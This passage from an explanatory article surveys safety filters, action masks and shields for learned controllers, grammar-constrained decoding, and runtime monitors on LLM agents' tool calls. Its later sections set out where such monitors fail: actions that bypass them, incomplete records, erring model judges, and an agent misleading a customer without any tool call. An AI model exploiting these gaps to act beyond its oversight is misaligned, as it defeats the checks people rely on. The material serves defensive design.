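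The comparison is less favourable to filtering than it looks. The filtered agents trained for 100,000 or 150,000 steps, but the fallback policy had already trained for 2 million, and the violation counts exclude that earlier training. CPO also had a smaller network and learns only from its current policy's data, whereas the filtered agents used SAC, which can reuse old data. The absence of violations with the rollout-based filter is more convincing, although the filter made its predictions in simulation, so they were not tested on a real car.

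### Why the best behaviour can come from bad proposals

The theorem concerns the executed actions, so a network can satisfy it while always proposing inadmissible ones. Suppose 0.81 is the best admissible acceleration, and one network proposes 0.81 while another proposes 2. After filtering, both cars accelerate at 0.81 and earn the same reward, so both networks are optimal.

The reward does not favor the network that proposes 0.81, so which network emerges may depend on the initial weights, the algorithm and chance. A penalty on corrections makes the rewards differ, but it also changes the goal, and the theorem then applies to the reward with the penalty included. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend deploying the network with the same filter it trained with.

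This also means that a high return with a filter in place is no evidence that the network has learned the rule. The quadrotor policy with 193 corrections per episode performed about as well as the unpenalised policy in the environment design, and neither could have followed the rule without the filter.

If the filter rarely corrects a network, the network may have learned the rule, or the most rewarding actions may happen to be admissible in the states it visits. Without the filter it might visit other states, so a test with the filter off provides different evidence.

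### Robots that learn to compete behind a filter

A network trained with the filter in place can still learn to use the freedom the filter leaves it. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two four-legged robots try to reach each other's touchdown line. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a collision, the robot moving faster towards the other is at fault.

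They first trained a filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with this filter as part of the environment, partly against earlier versions of the players, and kept the filter active during deployment. The policy received no model of the filter and no penalty for corrections, so it had to learn from experience how the robot moved under the filter's control.

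In simulation, the resulting players won more often than players trained with eight other safe reinforcement learning methods. They were also the least exploitable in the symmetric version of the game, where each pair of methods met in 3,900 trials. Exploitability was measured by how well a player's strongest opponent in the tests did against it. A real robot running the policy feinted past a human opponent to score and followed the person's quick changes of direction when defending. A robot trained with CPO collided with the person, and other robots left the field or fell.

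These results suggest that aliasing does not always need a special remedy. They do not show that the network itself learned to avoid fouls, because the filter was part of every player trained this way.

Wu and colleagues also extend the separation theorem to two-player games. If both filters are perfect, and neither player can gain by changing its strategy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. The result covers only opponents that also keep to safe actions, and the experiments use a learned filter that approximates a perfect one.

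### What happens without a mask

When an agent chooses actions from a list, a mask keeps it from proposing invalid ones. Without a mask, the agent tries invalid actions and has to learn that they achieve nothing or reduce its reward. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) found that this training can also teach the agent to avoid the same actions where they are valid.

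Their example is an agent that must walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. Descending is useless in the corridor, so training lowers its score there. But the network uses the same weights in every state, and the corridor and the staircase may look similar to it. The score for descending therefore also falls at the staircase, before the agent has reached it.

Suppose the network represents the corridor by the features (1, 0) and the staircase by (0.8, 0.6), and computes each action's score as a weighted sum of the features. If updates in the corridor lower the score for descending there by 5, they lower it at the staircase by 0.8 × 5 = 4. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that, if all n actions started out equally likely, the probability of descending at the staircase is then at most e⁻⁴/n. With 43 actions, the probability falls from 2.3% to at most 0.04%.

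The proof assumes that the features stay fixed, that the invalid action is always worse than some valid one, and that the features of the new state overlap with those of the visited states. Many algorithms include a bonus for random behaviour, which keeps the probability from reaching zero but makes learning less efficient.

In practice, features change during training, but the effect still appeared. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of descending when a staircase was available dropped below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. The agents eventually recovered much of the loss. With the most elaborate of three network designs, the average return was 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one.

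This matters for norms with rare exceptions. If a car is penalized whenever it crosses on red, training may also make it less likely to cross when it should make way for an ambulance, especially if ambulances were rare in training. Zabounidis and colleagues did not test traffic rules, but the mechanism would be the same if the network represents the two situations similarly.

A mask avoids this suppression, but it also removes a reason to learn when an action is valid. In the masked agents, the network's internal features for states where descending was valid correlated at about 0.8 or higher with those for states where it was not. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore added outputs that predict which actions are valid and trained them alongside the policy, which reduced the correlation to about 0.4.

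The extra training also raised the most elaborate network's return in Craftax from 45.6 to 48.8 with the mask still in place, but the other two designs did not improve. The main purpose of the training is to give the network information the mask had always supplied from outside. The designer still needs correct labels for valid actions during training, so the network can learn the rule only as well as someone has specified it.

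## What the network does without the constraint

In the red-light example, projection makes the car drive exactly the same whether the network outputs 2 m/s² or the admissible 0.81 m/s². Without projection, accelerating at 2 m/s² for one second would leave the car 14 m from the line, when it needs 18 m to stop.

The most direct way to tell such networks apart is a filter-off test, which runs a trained network without the constraint it trained with. The test can measure the return, which reflects how well the network does its task, and the number of violations. Both matter because a car that runs red lights may well arrive early and earn a high return.

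### A drone on a figure-eight path

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained networks to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure-eight path in five seconds. The drone earned up to 1 point at each of 250 steps for staying close to the path. It also had to stay within limits on its position, speed, tilt and rotation. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break the position limit.

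Some networks trained with a predictive filter and lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction the filter made. Others trained without a filter, and some of these lost a fixed amount of reward for each step that broke a limit. The table gives the average return, excluding these penalties, and its spread over five networks per setting, each flown from 100 starting points.

| Training | Penalty weight | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
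|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| Behind the filter | 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| Behind the filter | 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| Behind the filter | 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |
| No filter | 0 | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 |
| No filter | 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 |

With a correction penalty of 1, the return fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when the filter was off. A likely reason is that these networks had rarely been outside the limits during training, so they had little chance to learn how to get back. With a penalty of 10, the mean stayed at 210.7, but the spread rose from 14 to 50. No flight can score more than 250, so a spread that wide around a mean of 211 implies that some flights went very badly.

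The steady mean also doesn't show that the network had learned the limits. In testing, no network broke them while the filter was on, but every version did when it was off. Larger penalties led to fewer of these violations.

The return is a poor measure of compliance, as the networks trained without a filter show. They broke the limits in 67–83% of their training steps, depending on the penalty. They also scored higher with the filter off than with it on, probably because the limits keep a drone from following the path exactly.

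### A strategy game without its mask

Huang and Ontañón ran a similar test on their resource-gathering game by removing the mask from agents that had trained with it. The agents averaged a return of 40 on every map with the mask, but without it they averaged 33.5 on the smallest map, 25.9 on the next smallest and about 17 on the two largest.

On the largest map, the agents tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times in a 200-step game, compared with about 199 times for an agent choosing at random. The network had therefore learned something about which units it could command, even though a mask passes no gradient to the scores it blocks. The game ignores invalid choices, so these errors only wasted the agents' time, but a car's errors at a red light would be much more serious.

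The agents trained with a penalty instead of a mask made almost no invalid choices on this map, but they also earned almost no reward. Once the mask is removed, the agents trained with it still rank far ahead on return but far behind on compliance.

### Which set-ups make a network dependent

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents and tested them with and without a safety filter, also called run time assurance. The agents had to either balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, with a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached. Each set-up had ten agents with different random seeds. The researchers called an agent dependent if its return and success rate dropped significantly without the filter.

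In the experiments, agents sometimes became dependent on the filter they were trained with, and the random seed could determine which ones did. The clearest case was two-dimensional docking with the algorithm PPO and a filter that checks each action by simulating a fallback controller. These agents docked in 92% of tests with the filter on and 34% with it off. A small penalty for each intervention narrowed the gap to 73% with the filter and 46% without it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty docked about as often without the filter (92%) as with it (89%).

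Dependence was more common with PPO, which learns only from its current policy's data, than with SAC, which can reuse old data. But SAC agents struggled to dock at all, so the comparison is hard to interpret outside the pendulum task.

PPO did especially badly when the training data recorded the filter's action in place of the network's own proposal. On the pendulum, PPO agents trained this way lasted the full 200 steps with the filter on but only about 65 on average with it off. SAC agents trained the same way did equally well with and without the filter. This fits the advice of Krasowski and colleagues to record the executed action only when the algorithm can learn from another policy's data.

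The next table covers two-dimensional docking with PPO. The filter here uses a safe set computed in advance and switches to a fallback controller when the spacecraft is about to leave that set.

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps breaking a limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1 of 759 |
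| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
| Filter, executed action recorded | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

The agents that trained behind the filter without a penalty relied on it to stay within the speed limits, though their success rate doesn't show this. With the filter off, they docked almost as often but broke a speed limit in two-thirds of their steps. The agents that were also penalized when the filter intervened docked slightly more often and almost never broke a limit.

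Hamilton and colleagues found this type of filter the best for training. They suggest that it leaves the agent more room to explore because it intervenes only at the last moment, whereas filters that make minimal corrections guide the agent away from the boundary. Across all their experiments, the most reliable way to produce an agent that works without a filter was to train it without one and penalise violations. If violations during training are unacceptable, they recommend a filter with a penalty for each intervention.

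### Pedestrians on a curved road

In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) tested a filter that corrects the steering of a simulated car. The car had to follow a curved road with pedestrians standing on it. One agent trained with the filter and another without it, and each then drove 200 test episodes with the filter on and 200 with it off.

Neither agent hit anyone with the filter on. With it off, the agent trained without the filter hit a pedestrian in 8.5% of episodes, and the agent trained with it did so in 44%. The agent trained with the filter had only three collisions during training, so it had very little experience of what happens when a car steers towards a pedestrian. Its reward included a term for keeping away from obstacles but none for avoiding the filter's corrections.

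Ferlez and colleagues then moved the pedestrians by random distances, typically a metre or two. With the filter off, the collision rate rose to 34% for the agent trained without it and 60% for the agent trained with it. With the filter on, both rates stayed at zero. The filter receives the pedestrian's measured position, so it works equally well at the new positions. The avoidance behaviour that the networks had learned from collisions only partly carried over.

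The comparison used only one trained agent of each kind, and a different random seed might have given a larger or smaller gap. The filter also covered only pedestrians. By the end of training, the filtered agent hit the kerb in 30% of episodes, compared with 8% for the other agent, because steering away from a pedestrian often took the car towards the side of the road.

### Removing the filter from training as well

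Some experiments resemble filter-off tests but measure something else. In *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), the network chooses both a control action and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits save computing and communication but are riskier. A filter predicts the next state and switches to a conventional controller if that state is unsafe.

When Haroon and colleagues disabled the filter and its penalty, the average wait became 1.27 to 1.84 times shorter on three simulated machines, and a quadrotor strayed about three times as far from its position by their measure. But they seem to have removed the filter during training too. If so, the result shows that training with the filter helped the network find a better policy, but not how a network trained with the filter would behave without it.

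Haroon and colleagues also trained a network to hover a more detailed simulated drone, and the filter never intervened in the tests, even when they changed the drone's mass by 30% or disturbed its thrust. If a filter never changes an action, switching it off would not change the flight, so a log with no interventions provides the same information as a filter-off test under the same conditions, without the risk. They describe the lack of interventions as a property of the policy in the conditions they tested, not a guarantee for others.

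### Teaching the rule by penalising corrections

A penalty on corrections should, in theory, teach the network to comply by itself. If the network proposes the corrected action, the car does the same thing and the network avoids the penalty, so a policy that maximises the penalised reward never needs correcting in the states it visits.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make this argument but warn that it offers no guarantee in practice, since training may not find the best policy. This is partly because a squared penalty is almost zero near the limit. With a weight of 1, the car loses less than 0.01 points for proposing 0.9 m/s². Without the filter, one second at that acceleration would leave the car 14.55 m from the line at 10.9 m/s. It would need 14.85 m to stop, so an error that barely affects the reward would carry it 30 cm over the line.

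A larger weight increases the penalty for small errors, but it can also make the network too cautious. In the drone experiment, raising the weight from 10 to 100 lowered the return with the filter on from 210.7 to 202.4. A fixed penalty for each intervention avoids the weak signal near the limit, since a proposal of 0.9 is penalized as much as a proposal of 2, but moving from 2 to 1 then doesn't reduce the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with the squared penalty, while the docking agents of Hamilton and colleagues learned to comply almost perfectly with a fixed one.

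### Fading out a shield

A network can also learn from violations if the designer removes the constraint gradually. Carr and colleagues tested this on six grid-world tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. They trained the agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

With a probability of 0.9, the car's filter would fail to correct one inadmissible proposal in ten. The car would then sometimes run a red light and lose reward for it, which never happens under a permanent filter. The filter would still correct most inadmissible proposals, so the network could learn from these losses while driving reasonably well.

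The table shows the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks. Each episode could contain at most one.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Permanent | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

Fading worked about a hundred times better than a sudden switch-off. It still led to 27 violations during learning, so it is unsuitable for training outside a simulator if a single violation would be a disaster. The network also had not become as safe as the shield, since five violations remained.

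### Alternating between the task and the rule

In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) train a network to comply without a filter at run time. The network learns by imitating an expert's actions. Those actions may break the rule, but a filter is available during training to compute the closest admissible ones.

The obvious method is to add a penalty for inadmissible actions to the imitation loss. Suppose the expert accelerates at 2 m/s² and the limit is 0.81. With a penalty weight of λ, training minimises

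½(a − 2)² + ½λ(a − 0.81)²

for actions above the limit, and the best action is

a = (2 + 0.81λ)/(1 + λ).

This gives about 1.4 when λ is 1, 0.92 when λ is 10 and 0.82 when λ is 100. It never reaches the limit of 0.81, because the penalty's pull disappears there while the expert's example still pulls the action upwards. Very large weights also require smaller training steps, which slows training.

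Cao and Borrelli alternate between the two goals. Each round takes one step towards the expert's action, then several safety steps towards the closest admissible action. For example, a step towards the expert might raise the car's action from 0.81 to 0.93. If each safety step removes half of the excess over 0.81, three steps lower the action to about 0.825 and seven lower it to about 0.811. The number of safety steps per round grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the remaining excess shrinks towards zero.

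A real network is harder to adjust because it uses the same weights in every state, so correcting its action in one state changes its actions in others. It may be unable to match all the admissible targets at once. If the targets stay fixed during a round, training can get stuck with some actions still outside the admissible set. Cao and Borrelli therefore recompute the closest admissible action before every safety step, so the network only has to keep moving towards the set rather than hit particular points in it.

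Under certain conditions, the network's actions provably get arbitrarily close to the admissible set as training continues and the number of safety steps grows. The theorem covers only the states in the training data, and it doesn't guarantee that the actions are admissible after any finite amount of training. It also requires each safety step to move the network's actions, taken together, mostly in the direction of the needed corrections.

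### What happened on the racetrack

Cao and Borrelli tested the method on a simulated racing car that had to stay on an L-shaped track. None of the trained networks in this table had a filter during testing.

| Training | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
| Added penalty, same weight as interleaving | 149 of 720 (20.7%) | 5.209 s |
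| Interleaved training | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 s |

Even with the added penalty at its best weight, networks committed violations in 5.8% of episodes, about six times as many as with interleaved training. Four of the six interleaved networks had no violations. The filtered expert also had none, but networks that imitated it did, so admissible examples were not enough to produce a compliant network.

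The theorem does not explain this success, because its conditions did not hold. The filter needed to correct only 6–7.5% of the states used in the safety steps. Because the network shares its weights across states, 88–95% of the squared change fell on states that needed no correction. In a simpler problem, where about 70% of the training states needed correcting, the method worked much as the theory predicts. When Cao and Borrelli changed that problem so that only 1.5% of the training states needed correcting, extra safety steps stopped bringing the network closer to the best admissible policy.

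On the racetrack, the improvement came through the training data. The network gradually took over the driving, and the expert supplied the action it would have taken in each state the car reached. The safety steps changed how the network drove during training, and so changed which states the expert responded to.

To check this, Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain imitation on data from earlier runs. The new networks had violations in 13 of 360 episodes when the data came from an interleaved run, and in 110 of 360 when it came from a plain imitation run. Most of the benefit remained even though the new training included no safety steps. They did not repeat the test with data from the penalty method, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two methods also comes from the data.

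### Whether to keep the filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue for keeping the filter even after training with a penalty for corrections, because the guarantee covers the network and filter together, not the network alone. Training with the filter also prepares the network to work with it. On a real drone with the filter on, networks trained with the filter earned up to 20% more reward than networks trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. Their advantage over networks trained with a penalty for violations was only 1.5%, so the case for keeping the filter rests mainly on safety.

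The case for removing the filter is strongest when it is too cautious. Carr and colleagues give the example of a shield that blocks states that are "unfortunate but not safety-critical". A warehouse robot that must never brush against a cardboard box may lose a lot of time for little benefit. They add that a network without a shield can be easier to verify formally, since the analysis does not have to include the shield. A filter may also need more computation than a small machine can do between decisions. Cao and Borrelli point out that a filter that intervenes often can push the system far from the behaviour the designer wanted.

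The choice depends largely on how much harm a violation would do. A 1% failure rate is very good for a racing simulator, but a car that met 20 red lights a day and ran 1% of them would run one every five days on average. A car should keep the filter unless the filter's errors are more dangerous than the network's. For the warehouse robot, it would be reasonable to fade out the shield in simulation, measure the remaining violations and remove the shield if the rate is tolerable. That rate applies only to conditions like those in the tests, as the moved pedestrians showed.

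Designers can also use the filter to teach the network and then leave the filter on, which Cao and Borrelli call "a sensible fallback" for their own method. This may reduce performance only slightly. In the drone experiment, raising the correction penalty from 1 to 10 lowered the average return by less than 2% with the filter on, but raised it from 31.2 to 210.7 with the filter off.

The extra training matters most when the filter stops working or its model is wrong. In SAFTER, for example, the four-legged robot's safety on the hardest map depended heavily on how the network had been trained. In such cases, a network that usually proposes admissible actions gives the system some protection, but no guarantee.

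## Language models: restricted tokens and checked tool calls

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), which the system usually draws at random according to the model's probabilities. Engineers can mask tokens while the model generates text, or they can leave the text unrestricted and check the model's tool calls, which are requests to other software.

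### Masking tokens that would break a grammar

Programs that read a model's output usually need an exact format, such as JSON. Constrained decoding enforces the format with a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes how a checker masks every token that would make a valid output impossible. The system then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens, as with the masks on game actions.

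The checker tests whether a valid ending is still possible, so the model can't reach a point where no valid ending exists. This is premise 2 applied to text. Most of the engineering work is needed because one token can span several of the grammar's symbols or only part of one.

If the model finishes before it reaches its length limit, its output is certain to have the right form, but the content can still be wrong. Suppose a customer-service model must output a refund as an order number and an amount. A grammar can require the amount to be a whole number from 0 to 100, but it can't ensure that the customer is owed a refund. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes this kind of failure as "wrong answer, valid schema", where the schema is the list of required fields and their types.

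### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking can also make the model produce valid outputs that it would rarely produce without masking. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Each has one valid continuation, which the model would generate with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

Without a mask, the model produces the valid output starting with A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the one starting with B with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If a programmer samples until an output is valid, about 9% of the results (0.009/0.099) start with A.

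With token-by-token masking, 90% of outputs start with A. The mask doesn't change the first choice, because a valid ending exists after either token. Once the model has chosen A, the mask blocks what it would have written 99% of the time and forces the continuation that had a 1% probability.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. A model that assigns every string equal probability should produce 00000 once in 17 valid outputs, but with masking it produces 00000 half the time.

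The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the unmasked model would then complete a valid output. For A and B this gives 0.9 × 0.01 and 0.1 × 0.9, which restores the 9%. Computing that chance exactly is impractical for real text because it requires summing the probabilities of all valid continuations.

Grammar-aligned decoding is designed to approximate the corrected distribution. One algorithm, ASAp, draws an output and, if it is invalid, removes its probability before drawing again. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that this is slow when many errors are possible, because ASAp has to generate each error before it can remove it. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

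Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model, once per grammar, to predict the chance of a valid ending from information the checker already has. They tested it on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. On a standard measure of difference, the corrected outputs were four to five times closer to the target distribution than those from masking alone. The simpler version of their method took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. With a cap of 100 samples, ASAp was on average further from the target than plain masking. The correction only reweights tokens that the mask allows, so the format guarantee still holds.

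*GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask in place while training the model with rewards for complete outputs. The model may come to depend on the mask, as the game-playing agents trained with one did.

### Whether a required format makes answers worse

Several studies have found that models reason less accurately when they must answer in a fixed format, but masking seems to cause only a small part of the drop. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models on maths, science and logic problems in four formats. Merely asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while masking accounted for a loss of 1.6 points.

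Three recent closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. In one striking exception, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on the maths problems fell by 59 points when masking enforced a grammar for XML, another data format. Masking can therefore cause a large loss for a particular combination of model and format, even if the average loss is small.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared masked and unmasked answers from open models, using the same prompt and expected format. The masked answers were generally at least as accurate. They also proved that, for a given chain of reasoning, masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if that answer satisfies the constraint. Each rescaling divides an allowed token's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the probability cannot fall.

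This is consistent with the distortion because the theorem compares masking with a single unmasked attempt. Suppose the correct answer is the valid output that starts with B. The model produces it only 9% of the time without a mask and 10% of the time with one, so masking helps slightly. Drawing until an output is valid would produce it 91% of the time, but would take about ten draws per valid output.

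The theorem also doesn't apply if the constraint excludes the right answer. If a customer is owed 150 and the grammar only allows refunds up to 100, every refund the model can write is wrong. The designer can avoid this by including an option in the grammar to pass the case to a person.

Weak models do better if they can reason before the mask applies. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), a model with one billion parameters wrote an unconstrained draft before its constrained answer. On school maths problems, this raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid from 15% to 39%.

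### Rules on tool calls

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as one to cancel a booking. A mask can ensure that the request is well formed, but whether the agent may cancel the booking depends on the fare, the date and the airline's policy. Engineers therefore place a safety filter between the model and its tools.

The filter usually blocks a forbidden call and returns an error message, and the agent can then try something else. Making no call is often harmless in office software, so these filters have an easier fallback than a drone's filter does. But blocking calls can't make an agent fulfill a duty to act, such as returning a library book.

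*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules, each of which has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, a money transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user for confirmation. The software can evaluate rules before an action, after the agent observes its result, and when the agent finishes the task. A response can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a preset action or have the language model re-examine its plan. A rule that uses re-examination is not a hard constraint, because it relies on the model's judgement.

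Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated household robot given both safe tasks and hazardous ones, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, the robot carried out 79% of the hazardous tasks in the worst of ten categories. With the rules, it carried out no hazardous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would work against hazards nobody has described.

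They also had OpenAI's o1 language model write rules for the robot. About 96% of what these rules flagged was hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards.

### Results from simulated customer service

τ²-bench is a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy. Many of the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even a forbidden one. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of a small model's failures on the airline tasks left the database wrong without any error message. They wrote four checks that compare a proposed call with the database before it runs.

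In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) use a language model to translate the written policy into rules. An ordinary program then repairs or discards rules that cannot work. One draft rule for the shop blocked every tool, including the two that check identity, until the customer had proved their identity, so the agent could never have done anything. When Yu and colleagues skipped the program's repairs and removals, 8 of the 14 airline rules could not work.

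*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE that checks each tool call against a record of earlier events. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed correctly, judged mainly by whether the final database was right.

| Checks | Tasks | Agent | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
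| Reddy and colleagues | Airline | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | Airline | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| NOMOS | Airline | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS | Shop | Gemma 4 26B | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| FORGE | Airline | Average of three leading models | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE | Shop | Average of three leading models | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Checking calls can raise the success rate because a forbidden change often makes the task fail, while a blocked call lets the agent try again. The shop's tools already reject many forbidden requests, which may be why the checks made little difference there. The two NOMOS differences are small enough to be due to chance, although its agents were significantly more likely to succeed several times in a row on the airline tasks.

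NOMOS reduced violations much more clearly. The share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop, as measured with a separate set of hand-written rules. Nearly all the remaining violations were failures of premise 4, because they involved parts of the policy that the translated rules had missed or had not applied to every relevant tool.

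Some checks also blocked legitimate actions. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. All 161 blocks by their cancellation check were correct, but only 2 of the 42 by their baggage check were. Their software lets a call through if the check crashes, which avoids needless blocks but means that premise 1 doesn't hold in those cases.

In NOMOS, a rule based on "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" blocked cabin upgrades that the policy allows. The hand-written rules for measuring violations contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it.

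How much a rule lowers an agent's success rate also depends on the task. On AgentDojo, a test with office and banking tasks, NOMOS restricted many actions to recipients, channels and files that the user had named. Success on ordinary travel tasks fell from 75% to 70%, but success on tasks in the messaging service Slack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because those tasks often require the agent to act on names it finds by reading.

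### Norms that need more than one call

A check can enforce a limit on refund size by looking only at the tool call, but it also needs the database to enforce a rule about which bookings the agent may cancel. In one airline task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks of Reddy and colleagues solved this task in 16 of 16 attempts, because the check relies on the booking record rather than on what the customer says. Each set-up without the checks solved it at most once in 16 attempts.

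Other norms depend on what happened earlier. The airline's policy requires the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it, so the filter has to record whether the customer confirmed and whether the agent has already used that confirmation for another change. An email may be acceptable if its contents come from a public document but not if they come from a confidential file, even though the call to the email tool can look the same in both cases.

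FORGE handles these norms with a graph of messages, tool calls and results, in which each event links to the earlier events that may have influenced it. A rule can block an external email if the chain of influences includes both untrusted text and confidential data. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a rule on a group of agents that assess drug side effects. It required a supervisor's approval before the agents could query a US government database of drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without the monitor and none with it. Every final answer was correct in both conditions.

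*Sapien* (2026) describes a policy as a set of allowed sequences of tool calls. The policy permits a call only if the sequence so far, with that call added, could still be extended into an allowed one. A grammar mask applies the same test to tokens.

Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee requires every relevant action to pass through the monitor and the recorded facts to be accurate. These two conditions correspond closely to premises 1 and 3. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the value of such checks depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express. For example, if a manager approves a payment by phone and nobody logs it, the filter will block a permitted payment.

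Rules about an agent's history can also be too broad. On AgentDojo, agents that received a reminder of the user's request completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks without FORGE. They completed 33.2% when FORGE blocked all consequential actions after untrusted text entered their context. More detailed rules, based on where the target of each action came from, raised this to 62.5%.

Even a complete record of tool calls doesn't cover everything an agent does. An agent that talks a customer out of a valid refund with a misleading statement may make no tool call. Applying norms with open terms, such as "treat customers fairly", also requires judgement that a rule about tool-call arguments and dates can't provide.

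### Checks made by another model

A second language model can read the conversation and make that judgement. *Sapien* allows this for conditions that are hard to write in code. Even if the surrounding software always enforces the judgement, the check gives no hard guarantee that the agent keeps the norm, because the second model is a trained network that can be wrong in ways nobody has ruled out.

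Yu and colleagues compared their rules with a model that reads the whole dialogue to check each tool call that would change data. With a strong model as the checker, task success was about the same (47.2%, against 47.6% for the rules), but conversations took 74% longer. With a smaller model running locally, 16% of tasks succeeded on all five attempts, compared with 32% for the rules.

They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge calls by the clauses in their hand-written rules, and its verdicts differed from those of the rules on 77 of 159. In 30 of these cases, according to the records, the model got the facts wrong. For example, it classified bookings made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour cancellation window. The rules were wrong in three cases, and one remained unresolved.

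The other 43 disagreements were about interpretation, such as whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes announced together. The rules require a separate confirmation for each change, which is a defensible reading of the policy but not the only one. Code applies the same reading every time, whether or not the policy's author meant it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". But a wrong rule fails consistently, so once someone finds the mistake, they can correct it for all future calls.

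Designers can combine written rules with a model's check without weakening the guarantee if the model can only add refusals. The model may block legitimate calls or miss violations that the rules don't cover, but it can't approve a call that the rules forbid.
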